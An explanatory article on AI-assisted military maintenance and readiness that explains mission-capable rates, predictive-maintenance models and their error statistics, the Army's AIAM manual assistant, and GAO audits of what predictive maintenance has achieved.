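# Human-machine teaming in military command: AI in maintenance, logistics, readiness assessment and force planning

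## What is combat readiness, and which official requirements govern it?

Combat readiness is a military force's ability to fight and meet the demands of its missions. Armed forces now use software, some of it AI, to help produce and measure readiness. This software predicts when a vehicle or aircraft will break down, forecasts what supplies a force will need, estimates whether a unit is fit to fight, and drafts plans. Human-machine teaming is the usual name for people and software sharing a task, with each doing part of the judging or acting.

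The software's output often conflicts with an official requirement, a rule or figure with formal authority. For example, a manual may require a mechanic to replace a part after a set number of flying hours while the sensors indicate that the part is sound. Someone then has to decide which to follow. Most of the public evidence on such decisions is American.

### What readiness consists of

The definition above is close to the Pentagon's, as quoted in *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025.) In practice, officials use the word loosely, and they have presented budget requests for both spare parts and new equipment to Congress as readiness requests. *Defining Readiness*, a report by the Congressional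 Research Service, Congress's research staff, separated a narrow sense, the present state of training and maintenance, from a broad one that includes how large the force should be and what weapons it should have years from now. The narrow sense is the useful one for judging a unit today, while the broad one belongs to force planning, which means deciding what units, weapons and stocks a country should have in future years.

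Readiness in the narrow sense has four parts. A unit needs enough people in the right jobs, working equipment on hand, individual and unit training, and supplies such as spare parts, fuel and ammunition. Strength in one part does little to make up for a gap in another. For example, a tank without a transmission can't be driven, however good its crew. Readiness also decays, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* describes continual training and resourcing before and after every deployment just to maintain a unit's readiness.

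For equipment, the common measure is the mission-capable rate, the share of time that it can perform at least one of its missions. A squadron with ten aircraft has 300 aircraft-days in a 30-day month. If the aircraft were safe to fly and fit for at least one mission on 180 of those aircraft-days, the rate is 60 percent. If they could perform every mission on only 90 of the 180, because a radar or jammer wasn't working on the other 90, the "fully mission capable" rate is 30 percent. A commander who sees only the first figure will get a more favorable picture of the squadron's readiness.

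The rate also depends on which aircraft are counted. For the F-35 fighter, it covers only aircraft in the possession of F-35 units, according to *Military Readiness*, GAO testimony to the Senate (Maurer, 2026). If two more of the imaginary squadron's aircraft had spent the month at a repair depot, they would not count. Including them would lower the rate from 60 percent to 50. An aircraft that can fly "at least one mission" also may not be able to perform its most important one. GAO's *Air Force Needs More Focused Metrics and a Risk-Based Mitigation Plan* (2026) found that the Air Force's measures for its tanker fleet do not specifically account for whether a tanker can refuel other aircraft, which is its main job.

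### How a unit's condition becomes a rating

Nobody in a headquarters can read the records of every squadron and battalion, so units condense them into reports. According to *Rack RR*, an online guide to readiness reporting from the Army War College, these reports traditionally cover how many people and how much equipment a unit has, and what state they are in. Scoring rules then turn this information into grades. A book from Marine Corps University lists the separate rules for personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training, and defines the "C-levels", the grades that American units report.

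According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, commanders submit their reports to the Defense Readiness Reporting System, which combines them across the services. Under a Department of Defense directive (2015), the system also highlights deficiencies in training, personnel, equipment, ordnance and supply so that staffs can assess how each affects the unit's missions. The Joint Staff prepares two assessments of the whole force for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

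Suppose a battalion has 95 percent of its soldiers but a third of its tanks are waiting for parts. Its mechanics know which parts, but a reader several levels up sees a grade first and has to look further for the details, which can be slow. *Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) cites the Army's undersecretary, who counted 42 separate Army systems for training and readiness and said that commanders need hundreds of working hours to compile anything close to a coherent picture. Much of the appeal of software that reads the underlying records directly is that it could reduce this work. A separate worry is that a commander's grade can mislead.

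### Four official requirements

Four kinds of requirement do most of the governing, and different people set each one.

A maintenance interval specifies how often crews must inspect or replace something, in miles, flying hours or calendar time. In the United States, each armed service sets its own maintenance requirements. The Navy has a maintenance plan for every class of ship, listing all the tasks needed to keep its systems working through their service life, and a standing working group reviews those plans. Militaries use intervals because they are predictable, so planners know months ahead how many hours and parts they will need, and a tired crew chief does not have to argue about whether a safety-critical inspection is due.

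Supply rules govern how many spare parts to hold and on what terms a unit may draw one. The services and the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's central supplier, divide the work of storing and distributing parts, and the services still make some of the decisions about how much to stock. According to GAO, they base stock levels on the number of items due for maintenance, the maintenance schedule, how often a part has needed replacing, and engineers' estimates. Parts can take anywhere from days to years to arrive, so stock levels have to be set long before the need is certain. When a unit draws an expensive part that a depot can overhaul, it is expected to send back the broken one, which supply staff call a carcass. Schwartz and colleagues report that ships must keep parts records that are at least 98 percent accurate, but that the Pentagon's inspector general found accuracy between 83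 and 95 percent on ten Navy ships in the Indo-Pacific region.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a readiness reporting system. Commanders supply the ratings, which are judgements with official standing. The ratings are meant partly to inform Congress and partly to direct help. If a unit is short of people, the personnel system should fill its posts first; if its equipment is broken, it should get parts and workshop time. An overly generous rating therefore does harm, because the mechanics go to other units instead.

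Finally, a force requirement is the number of units, ships or weapons that a plan or law calls for. Regional commanders state what forces they need for their missions, and Congress occasionally sets a number by law. The US Navy, for example, must have at least 31 amphibious warfare ships, which carry Marines and their landing craft. After the Navy decided to retire some of these ships early and cancelled their maintenance, Congress barred it from retiring several of them. A force requirement is meant to protect a capability that takes decades to build from officials who would rather spend the money elsewhere this year. However, a simple count can include ships that are not fit to sail. In late 2024 GAO found that half of the Navy's 32 amphibious ships were in poor condition, and it recommended that the Navy and Marine Corps agree on how many must be *available* at any one time.

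### Three ways to time a repair

Sensor data contradicts the maintenance interval more directly than it does the other three requirements, and GAO's example of a vehicle tyre illustrates why.

Under reactive maintenance, mechanics replace the tyre after it fails. If it fails at speed, it may damage the suspension and injure people. If it fails somewhere remote, the service may have to send the parts and specialists to fit them. Officials told GAO that reactive maintenance can be the most expensive approach.

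Preventive maintenance replaces a tyre every 30,000 miles or every three years, whatever its condition. This prevents many bursts, but it also discards good tyres, and a tyre driven only on gravel may still burst before 30,000 miles.

Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with the history of similar tyres to estimate when a particular tyre is near failure. The mechanic then replaces it shortly before that point, at a workshop that has the spare and the staff. GAO defines predictive maintenance broadly as any use of condition monitoring or past data to anticipate repairs, and some of the methods involve no AI. The savings require up-front spending on sensors, data storage and training.

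A single vehicle or aircraft may use all three kinds of maintenance, because a cabin lamp doesn't need a sensor and a helicopter gearbox is too dangerous to run until it breaks. According to Navy figures for fiscal year 2021, maintenance on the F/A-18 fighter was 40 percent reactive, 39 percent preventive and 21 percent predictive. On the Navy's main class of destroyers, it was 55 percent reactive, 45 percent preventive and 0 percent predictive.

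### How much the software may do

Maintenance software can inform, recommend, or act unless stopped, depending on how much the service has delegated to it. For example, software might estimate that a tyre has 400 miles left. If it only informs, it displays the estimate and the mechanic decides what to do. If it recommends, it prompts the mechanic to replace the tyre before Friday's convoy, and the mechanic accepts or declines. If it acts unless stopped, it orders the tyre and books the workshop, and the work goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. The Army's maintenance dashboards for its aircraft show personnel specific prompts, so they count as software that recommends. Military writers use "AI decision support system" for software that gathers data, produces assessments or options for a person to decide on, and may help carry out the decision.

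Much of the practical difference is that when a busy crew doesn't respond, a display or prompt leaves the old schedule in force, while a system that acts unless stopped goes ahead. Such a system leaves more room for automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when available evidence shows it to be wrong.

How much software is allowed to do does not determine whether its output can replace a maintenance requirement. Even readings from a simple display can do so if the service has granted a maintenance credit, which is formal approval to use monitoring data to replace, extend or shorten a mandatory interval. Without the credit, a mechanic must still change a tyre at a mandatory 30,000 miles, even if accurate monitoring data show that it is in good condition.

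### How far US forces fall short

The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems, according to GAO's 2022 figure, but its equipment mostly misses the goals the services set for it. In March 2025, GAO reported that 42 of 45 types of military aircraft missed their mission-capable goals in fiscal year 2024, 27 of them by more than ten percentage points.

That figure is seldom qualified, but it should be, because the Navy and the Marine Corps began in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to manage their fleets by the number of mission-capable aircraft instead of the rate. Maurer told the Senate in March 2026 that GAO could no longer assess them against annual rate goals for the years that followed. The firmer count for 2024 covers only the Army and the Air Force, where 25 of 27 aircraft types missed their goals. Only two of the 27, a drone and an old utility helicopter, met their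 goals in most years from 2015 to 2024.

The mission-capable rate of the F-35, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programme, fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop in the stricter, fully mission-capable rate partly to new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late, and partly to scarce parts and corrosion. The programme office aims for a mission-capable rate of 80 percent by 2030 and estimates that its plan would cost more than $12 billion in additional spending over five years.

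Shortages of parts and skilled people underlie these rates and appear in almost every audit. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate that the Air Force needs $8.9 billion in spare parts that it has no money for. The age of its aircraft makes the parts shortage worse. The average Air Force aircraft is about 30 years old, up from 17 in 1994, and some of the firms that made the original components have closed and left no technical drawings. The four services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in 2021 than in 2007. Maurer reports that only two trained technicians are available for one kind of work on the B-2 bomber. In a GAO survey of Navy ships' executive officers, 63 percent said that finishing repairs at sea with the sailors they had was moderately to extremely difficult.

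Prediction cannot fix these shortages of fuel pumps and B-2 technicians, but it can help a commander decide which aircraft should get the available parts and technicians first. It can also give supply staff more warning, which is useful only if they are allowed to act on it.

### A part that has not yet broken

Spare parts are often unavailable when software predicts a failure. The Air Force has been trying out predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker since 2019. If software forecasts that a KC-135 pump will soon fail, the unit asks for a replacement while the old pump still works. The unit therefore has no broken pump to send to the depot, and the stock level is based on how often such pumps were replaced in the past, with no allowance for early requests. GAO found that predictive maintenance had raised demand for spares across the services because units were requesting parts before they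 had broken ones to hand in. Air Force officials told visiting GAO auditors that there were no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135.

Following the supply rule will ground a tanker if the forecast is right, possibly far from home. If the forecast is wrong, replacing the pump early removes a good part and uses a spare that another, already grounded aircraft needed. Forecasts are sometimes wrong. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew of the destroyer USS *Mason* did not act on the software's prompts, which they doubted partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. The services have started to let units order certain parts before they are needed, but they still have to decide who may commit a scarce spare to an aircraft that can still fly, and how accurate a forecast must be to justify it.

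## How do AI tools tell a maintenance unit what to repair and when?

AI tools collect data on a machine, look for abnormal readings, and estimate how likely the machine is to fail or how long it will last. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software alerts a mechanic, who inspects the part and may replace it. The mechanic's findings should then go back into the data to improve the next estimate. Errors at any step can lead a mechanic to discard a good pump or leave a failing one on an aircraft.

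### From a reading to an estimate

Some of the data come from the machine itself. Many aircraft carry health and usage monitoring systems, which continuously record measurements such as altitude, airspeed and torque. As *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) explains, these records let engineers work out how much wear each flight caused instead of having to assume the worst case. Army trucks have onboard computers that log sensor readings and store a fault code when a reading goes out of range. The rest come from paperwork, mainly the work orders that mechanics open and close for each job.

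The simplest way to detect a problem is to set an alarm at a fixed limit, but the damage may be well advanced by the time it sounds. A better method is to calculate what a reading should be at the current speed and load, then track the gap between the expected and actual readings. An oil temperature that is normal at full throttle may be a bad sign at idle. *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures* (2026), a study of marine diesel engines, also tracks how fast the gap is changing. This can warn a crew before any reading reaches its alarm limit, in time to shut the engine down or steer away from obstacles. The study drew on data from one engine failure, which is too little to reliably estimate how many others the method would miss.

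Software can learn to recognise abnormal readings in two ways, which *Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) compared using real data from helicopter engines. One model learned from examples that people had labelled as healthy or faulty. The other, an autoencoder, learned only from healthy engines. An autoencoder compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It rebuilds familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error is a warning. The labelled approach performed strongly where failure records existed, and the autoencoder detected faults effectively without them. However, the autoencoder may also give a warning when a helicopter is flown in a new but harmless way.

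Engineers estimate one of two quantities to judge how soon a part is likely to fail, since an abnormal reading alone doesn't show this. The *hazard rate* is the rate at which parts that have survived so far are now failing. If a pump's hazard rate is a constant 0.001 per flying hour, its chance of failing in the next 20 hours is 1 − e^(−0.001 × 20), or just under 2 percent. For parts that wear out, the rate rises with age. *Remaining useful life* is the number of hours, miles or flights before the part fails. A supply planner can use hazard rates to estimate how many pumps a fleet will need next month. A crew chief deciding whether an aircraft can make Friday's flight would rather have the remaining life, ideally with a margin of error, because an estimate of 40 hours calls for a different decision if the margin is 35 hours rather than 5.

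### One truck's sensors or the whole fleet's history

Sensor-based models estimate the condition of a particular machine. Kuiper, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults*, built one from data the US Army collected on vehicles in ordinary use. They had fault codes and 38 sensor readings for each of 200 vehicles. Their model forecasts a vehicle's readings for the next half-hour and uses them to predict whether a fault code will appear in that time.

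Kuiper and colleagues scored the model by the chance that it would give a higher risk to a randomly chosen half-hour with a fault than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.95, and two simpler neural networks scored 0.52 and 0.46. A second version reached 0.978, but in that test it received information derived from the actual sensor readings of the half-hour it was meant to forecast. The team argues that a mechanic would know roughly equivalent facts, such as the vehicle's mileage and engine age, but 0.95 is still the safer figure. Half an hour's warning is enough time to stop a truck from leaving but not to order a new transmission, and the team lists forecasts of several hours as future work.

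A fleet-history model uses repair records and needs no sensors. Jang, Nana and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Breakdown Risk Based on Historical Maintenance Data*, used more than 50,000 repair entries from one US Air Force base to estimate whether each ground vehicle would be in the workshop in a given week. The model's inputs were the vehicle's identity, type, age and use, the unit that had it, and the weeks since its last visit. They trained it on the earlier 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest, since a workshop would also have to predict later visits from earlier records.

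The predictions were better than chance but weak. The average predicted risk was 10.4 percent for weeks when a vehicle went in for repair and 7.0 percent for weeks when it did not. These figures are too close for any threshold to separate the two kinds of week cleanly. Age alone was almost useless as a predictor, but age and vehicle type together did much better, because an old aircraft loader and an old pickup have been used very differently.

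Even a rough estimate of this kind can help a fleet manager keep enough vehicles available. The base had six trucks for fuelling aircraft from hydrants and had agreed to keep at least three working, so a manager could use the risk figures to avoid calling in four at once. The manager could not use them to detect that one truck's gearbox was slipping. Work orders are useful for planning staffing and stock weeks ahead, but sensor data is better for deciding whether a particular truck should leave today. A service with both can start from the usual failure rate for that type of vehicle and adjust it for the sensor readings.

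### What to do with an alert that is usually wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000 pumps of the same type and 20 of them will fail soon. A model flags 65 pumps, with these results:

| | Will fail soon | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real failures that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are right, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent. The model wrongly flags only 5 percent of the sound pumps, but there are so many of them that three out of four alerts are false alarms. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the model classifies 94.7 percent of the pumps correctly, while software that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent correctly.

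Whether to replace a flagged pump depends on what a failure costs. If *p* is the chance that the pump will fail, replacing it early saves money on average when *p* times the cost of a failure is more than the cost of early replacement. With *p* at 16/65, a failure has to cost more than about four times as much as early replacement.

If replacing a pump early costs $10,000 and a failure costs $50,000, replacing all 65 flagged pumps costs $650,000 and avoids $800,000 in failure costs. If a failure costs only $30,000, the same work avoids $480,000, and the service would spend less by ignoring the alerts.

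The calculation assumes that the new pump won't fail in the same period, that the mechanic breaks nothing while fitting it, and that a spare is available which no other aircraft needs more. It also assumes that the model's error rate is the same in service as in testing. The cost of early replacement has to include the useful life lost by discarding a sound pump, and the cost of a failure has to include consequences such as recovering a stranded aircraft and cancelling its mission. A cost ratio is a poor guide where a failure could kill the crew.

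The calculation above also treats the 65 flagged pumps alike, although the model may put one at 60 percent risk and another at 8. Applying the rule to each pump makes more sense and also gives the alert threshold. If a failure costs five times as much as early replacement, the threshold should be one-fifth, or 20 percent. This works only if the model's percentages match actual failure rates, so that about a fifth of the pumps it puts at 20 percent fail. A lower threshold catches more failures but also sends mechanics to more pumps that are sound.

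Inspecting pumps before replacing them can make a model with poor precision useful. Suppose a $1,000 check reliably separates failing pumps from sound ones. Checking all 65 flagged pumps costs $65,000, and replacing the 16 bad ones costs $160,000. The service then comes out well ahead even if a failure costs only $30,000. An alert that is right a quarter of the time can therefore justify inspecting a pump even when it doesn't justify replacing it. This requires a cheap check, and some parts are hard to inspect without taking much of the engine apart.

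Some commercial operators report much higher precision. GAO cites an airline that claims more than 95 percent of its predictive prompts are valid. At that precision, replacing a part early saves money on average even if a failure costs only slightly more than a planned replacement.

### High scores on simulated engines

Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, report similarly high figures for what they describe as combat aircraft engines, but their data come from a NASA program that simulates wear in commercial jet engines. Researchers have used this program for years to compare prediction methods.

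Their model, a neural network designed for sequences, uses readings from an engine's last 50 flights to estimate how many flights remain. They trained it on 100 simulated engines and tested it on another 100, where its typical error was about 13 flights. On a harder set, with six flight conditions and two kinds of fault, the error was about 16.

Overestimating how many flights an engine has left is more dangerous than underestimating, because the engine may fail in the air. NASA's scoring formula therefore penalizes overestimates more. An estimate that is *d* flights too high scores e^(*d*/10) − 1 penalty points, and one that is *d* flights too low scores e^(*d*/13) − 1, so an error of 20 flights scores 6.4 points if the estimate is too high and 3.7 if it is too low. Ürgen and Altınel used the formula only to grade their model. They trained it on squared error, which penalizes errors in either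 direction equally, and its errors were split about evenly between too high and too low.

They then set an alert at 30 remaining flights, which they consider a realistic amount of time to schedule the work and get parts. In the test, 25 engines were that close to failure. The model caught 24 of them and raised two false alarms, for a recall of 96 percent and a precision of 92 percent.

Precision would be much lower in most real fleets, because a quarter of the test engines were close to failure and real fleets usually have a smaller share. If the model made the same proportion of errors on the 1,000 pumps, it would catch about 19 of the 20 failing ones and wrongly flag about 26 of the 980 sound ones, so precision would fall to about 42 percent. Because only 25 test engines were near failure, one more miss would have lowered recall by four points.

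Ürgen and Altınel built a simulator in which a commander can represent combat by choosing a number that multiplies the stress on an engine. At 1.45 times normal stress, one engine's estimated life fell from about 122 flights to 48. That estimate may be roughly right, but they had no combat flight records to check it against.

### Why failures are hard to learn from

Researchers turn to simulated engines because real failures are scarce. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) used records of commercial aircraft compressors that ran until they failed. It says such data is rarely available because the parts last for years and companies keep their records private. There are also few recent studies on naval propulsion, according to *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval-Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic* (2026).

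When a catastrophic fault destroys an aircraft, the data are often lost with it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that military maintenance models may therefore learn mainly from machines that survived. Kuiper and colleagues had no failure records for their Army vehicles and used fault codes instead, reasoning that codes tend to precede real failures. Their 0.95 therefore measures how well the model predicts the fault codes a truck's computer will report, and the study does not show how many of the trucks then broke down.

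Changes in use cause a different problem. In the compressor study, wear followed systematically different patterns from one aircraft to another, and even from one mounting position to another. Military vehicles can go through sharper changes. A truck that has spent five years on paved roads at a base may be in a desert next month, carrying more weight, with a new driver who pays less attention to the clutch.

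The way researchers test a model can hide this weakness. Kuiper and colleagues divided their data at random, so stretches of driving from the same vehicle could appear in both the training set and the test set. A model can do well on such a test by learning the characteristics of individual trucks. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), a research review, describes a truck-fleet study that recommends holding back one whole vehicle at a time for testing. Kuiper and colleagues defend their choice by saying that an army would keep updating the model as each vehicle is driven. This is reasonable for a truck that has already supplied the 36 hours of readings their method trains on, but it leaves open how well the method would work on a newly arrived truck.

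Preventive maintenance also removes much of the evidence of when parts would fail. If mechanics replace every pump at 500 hours, the records show that most pumps lasted at least that long, but not how much longer they would have run. Statisticians call such records *censored*. A poorly designed model might count each replacement as a failure and predict that pumps fail at 500 hours. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for such data, uses the probability of failing at 400 hours for a pump that failed then, and the probability of lasting beyond 500 hours for a pump removed in working order at 500.

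That correction works only if the mechanics removed pumps for reasons unrelated to the pumps' condition. In practice, a good mechanic removes a pump that sounds rough. Weak pumps then leave the data before they fail, so the model overestimates how long pumps last.

Acting on a prediction makes it harder to check. Once a mechanic replaces a flagged pump, that pump can no longer fail in service, so the records look the same whether the alert was correct or false. Unless somebody tests the old pump at the depot and reports the result, the service can't calculate the model's precision (the share of its alerts that were correct), and the software has no outcome to learn from.

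Much of the existing maintenance data is too poor for AI tools to learn from. In *Dirty Data*, Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026), US Army officers who work as data scientists and data analysts, examined the records of 4,097 Army bulldozers. They judged more than 82 percent of 196,516 observations useless. About 62 percent of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies in their records, such as an odometer that ran backwards. In a typical month, over half of the mechanics' labour entries were for 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes), but many of the tasks recorded this way should take several hours, according to the Army's manuals.

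Callahan and colleagues blame incentives rather than laziness. Every day, soldiers have to enter hours into a system they get nothing from, and their commanders face a quarterly assessment on the totals. Model design can't do much about this, because distance driven and time since the last repair are among the most obvious inputs to a fleet-history model, and a mechanic who types in any number to finish the form corrupts them.

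### AIAM, an assistant for mechanics

Armed forces are trying out AI assistants that help mechanics find and fix faults once a machine is in the workshop. The assistants are language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and they help mechanics use long manuals. The manual for one version of the Abrams tank fills seven volumes and thousands of pages, according to 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. The US Army's pilot, Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), comes from its Communications-Electronics Command.

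*Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing* (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025) describes how soldiers used the tool, AIAM, during a six-day trial with a support battalion. A soldier enters the stock number of the equipment, such as a generator or a command computer, and describes the problem, perhaps as briefly as "screen broke". AIAM finds the right manual and lists the steps for diagnosing and repairing the fault. If that doesn't work, it passes the case to a civilian expert, who tries to help remotely and sends someone in person as a last resort. Chmielewski and Murphy report "overwhelmingly positive feedback" from the soldiers, but Murphy is AIAM's lead developer, and the feedback doesn't measure how many repairs were correct.

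Early versions of AIAM often gave fluent answers that had no basis in the manual. Colonel Cory Armstead, who helps run the programme, told Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, that the team had at first put a manual and an AI model together, asked questions, and got "a lot of hallucinations". A language model generates plausible text, so it can give a torque setting that is plausible but wrong. After several attempts the team changed the method, and AIAM now searches digitised manuals for the relevant passages and draws its answers directly from them.

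This reduces fabrication but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The search may find the page for a different version of the same generator, or the manual itself may contain a mistake, which the assistant will then repeat. In *CECOM ILSC brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*, an article on the Army's own website, Chmielewski (2026) credits human oversight with keeping AIAM "100 percent accurate" but gives no test results to support the figure. According to the same article, the developers use a dashboard to collect problems flagged by users, including errors and omissions in the manuals, some of them decades old. Correcting those errors may turn out to be one of the more valuable things AIAM does.

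By October 2026 the team had digitised 200 to 250 manuals. 商傳媒 reports a goal of about 7,500, so AIAM covered roughly 3 percent of that goal. About 4,000 users had given feedback, mostly asking for more equipment or changes to procedures. The Army still trains mechanics on paper manuals as a backup, as its regulations require.

People check AIAM's work at several points. When a soldier records a fault, a supervisor reviews the entry and decides what level of repair it needs. Soldiers can also use AIAM to report whether equipment is ready. A supervisor must approve these reports before they enter the Global Combat Support System-Army, the Army's main logistics system (Chmielewski, 2026, *AIAM well underway with capabilities on full display*). Supply clerks can use AIAM to check current stock and see the combined repair requests, which they use to order parts through the same logistics system.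 AIAM gives clerks clearer requests sooner, but it does not remove the shortage of spares.

The team is developing a feature called Battleshort for soldiers under fire, who may not have time for a guided conversation with software. It skips the AI and sends the case to a human expert. DVIDS's *Augmented reality transforms Army maintenance and training* describes another Army project, which overlays the manual's instructions on the mechanic's view of the equipment and connects the mechanic to specialists.

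AIAM's routine-inspection feature helps soldiers follow the existing preventive schedule by listing the checks due at each interval and producing an inspection form they can edit. AIAM does not yet forecast failures as the pump model does, though Army publicity has been less careful about this distinction. In June, Chmielewski (2026) wrote in *CECOM ILSC brings its AI innovation to Soldiers and stakeholders* that logged equipment histories feed AIAM's "predictive analytical capabilities". Four months later, Armstead described forecasting repairs as "the vision". A separate Army effort, Next Generation Command and Control, is already working with companies on predicting repairs from sensors and past performance.

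To forecast failures, AIAM would need reliable records of what broke, when, and after how much use. It might collect better records than the Army has now, because a soldier who describes a fault to get help has a reason to describe it accurately. Callahan and colleagues saw something similar with an experimental Army tool that tracks the training of aircraft mechanics. The tool saved its users time, and its data were clean enough to model how mechanics' skills develop. AIAM's developers would still have to find out what happened after each repair, including whether the removed part was really failing.

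## Has predictive maintenance made more equipment ready for use?

The US armed services report that predictive maintenance has saved money, freed mechanics' time and prevented accidents. They have published much less evidence that it has made more aircraft, ships or vehicles available. All three reported benefits can occur without a change in a fleet's mission-capable rate.

### What auditors found in 2022

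The fullest public baseline is GAO's December 2022 audit. Over 13 months, its auditors read policies and budget requests, sent the services written questions, interviewed officials, and visited or spoke with units using the tools. These included an Army infantry division and a helicopter brigade in Georgia, Marine logistics groups in North Carolina and Japan, aircraft test squadrons in Maryland, a tanker wing in Washington State and a bomber wing in Texas. GAO warned that its selection doesn't represent the rest of the force. It picked equipment and units that were most relevant or had made the most progress, so the audit should, if anything, have shown the tools at their best.

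None of the U.S. military services regularly replaced parts because of a forecast that they would fail. The Pentagon first told the services to pursue predictive maintenance in 2002, and told them again in 2007. By 2022 every Apache and Black Hawk helicopter in the Army carried the technology, but mechanics did not routinely use it to change a part early or put off a scheduled job. Some Army officials still considered it somewhat experimental.

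The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) was originally meant to test whether selected programmes met their goals for cost and availability. The auditors dropped that test at the planning stage because no service had fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system, and they examined policies, plans and training instead. They counted predictive maintenance as fully implemented if mechanics regularly replaced parts based on forecasts, not just in tests or pilot programmes.

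### What the services say they gained

The services did give GAO examples of success, mostly officials' estimates from small or early programmes:

| Equipment | Fleet size and period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Marine amphibious assault vehicles | Size not given; 18 months | Downtime down 32 percent, maintenance hours down 69 percent, availability up 6 percent |
| Army Black Hawk helicopters | Size not given; six years | $215 million in costs avoided, 5,324 maintenance hours freed, spending on parts down 16 percent |
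| Army wheeled vehicles | About 2,500; six years | $24 million in costs avoided |
| Navy F/A-18 fighters and related jets | About 400; from 2019 | $110 million in costs avoided, breathing incidents down about 80 percent |
| Navy and Marine H-1 helicopters | Size not given; from fiscal year 2016 | About 29 emergency landings avoided; $100 million in costs avoided over five years |
| Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | Eight; under two years | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million avoided |
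| Air Force B-1 bombers | Ten; two years | $5 million saved |

Only the Marine amphibious vehicles have an availability figure, a rise of 6 percent alongside a 32 percent fall in downtime. If a vehicle is available whenever it isn't down, these figures are consistent only if availability rose from about 84 percent to about 89 percent. (If the Marines meant six percentage points, it rose from about 81 percent to 87 percent.) When most of a fleet is already available, even a large cut in downtime makes only a few more vehicles available.

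The figures for hours saved are harder to connect to readiness. The Black Hawk programme freed fewer than 900 hours a year, less than half of one full-time mechanic's working year. A single Army truck company in Hawaii saved about 6,100 hours in one year by changing how often it did routine jobs such as oil changes. It could have made this change to its preventive schedule without forecasting any breakdowns.

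The hours that predictive maintenance saves add to readiness only if mechanics spend them on other repairs. The services decide how many mechanics a unit needs partly by the hours it has logged, so a unit that saves time risks losing positions. The Army exempted the Hawaii company from such cuts, but officials told GAO that these exemptions were temporary.

An avoided cost is money that officials believe they would otherwise have spent, so the estimate depends on how many of the flagged parts would have failed. In the earlier example, only 16 of the 65 flagged pumps were about to fail. At $50,000 per failure, the avoided costs were $800,000, but an official who counted all 65 pumps as prevented failures would report $3.25 million. Neither figure subtracts the cost of the new pumps.

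The most convincing individual cases concern safety. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the general in charge of Army aviation maintenance said the warning may have saved two lives. The parts that mechanics replaced on H-1 helicopters included cracked and contaminated bearings. A cracked bearing is physical evidence that the alert was right, although the number of emergency landings prevented is an estimate. These cases provide little evidence about availability, because an alert that grounds a helicopter for a week may save its crew and still lower that month's mission-capable rate.

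Breathing incidents on the Navy's F/A-18 and related jets, in which low oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure impairs the pilot's performance, rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. In 2019 the Navy introduced software that flags parts as they degrade, and it reports that incidents then fell by about 80 percent. If the Navy measured that fall from the 2017 peak, about 33 incidents a year remained, still well above the 2010 figure. The fall is large enough that the software plausibly contributed, but how much depends on what else the Navy changed on those jets in the same years.

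### Why the figures do not establish cause

A service has to estimate what would have happened without the software before crediting it with an improvement. Army aviation officials told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits but had neither a specific measure nor enough past data to show cause and effect. The services mostly relied on general measures, such as the mission-capable rate, and on professional judgement. None of the reported successes included a comparison with a similar group of machines maintained without the software.

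The Army credits predictive maintenance with cutting spending on parts for its Chinook helicopters by 23 percent, and says that Chinook battalions avoided $24 million in costs. Yet GAO's 2026 testimony reports that the current model, the CH-47F, missed its mission-capable goal in every year from fiscal 2015 to 2024. Programme officials pointed to a shortage of mechanics at the depots. It is hard to tell from such a general measure whether predictive maintenance helped, because the mission-capable rate might have been even lower without it.

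The way the services choose parts for these programmes can also create an apparent improvement. Air Force officials told GAO that they look for "top degraders", the parts that do most to keep aircraft from flying, and also consider data and the supply of spares. Suppose 20 kinds of part each fail ten times a year on average, with random variation from year to year. In one year the worst three might fail 17, 15 and 14 times, or 46 in all. The next year those three would probably fail about 30 times in total, a fall of about a third, even without any intervention. This effect is called *regression to the mean*. Some parts really are worse than others, so failures of actual top degraders would fall only part of the way to the average, but a programme that starts with them will tend to look successful even if it has no effect.

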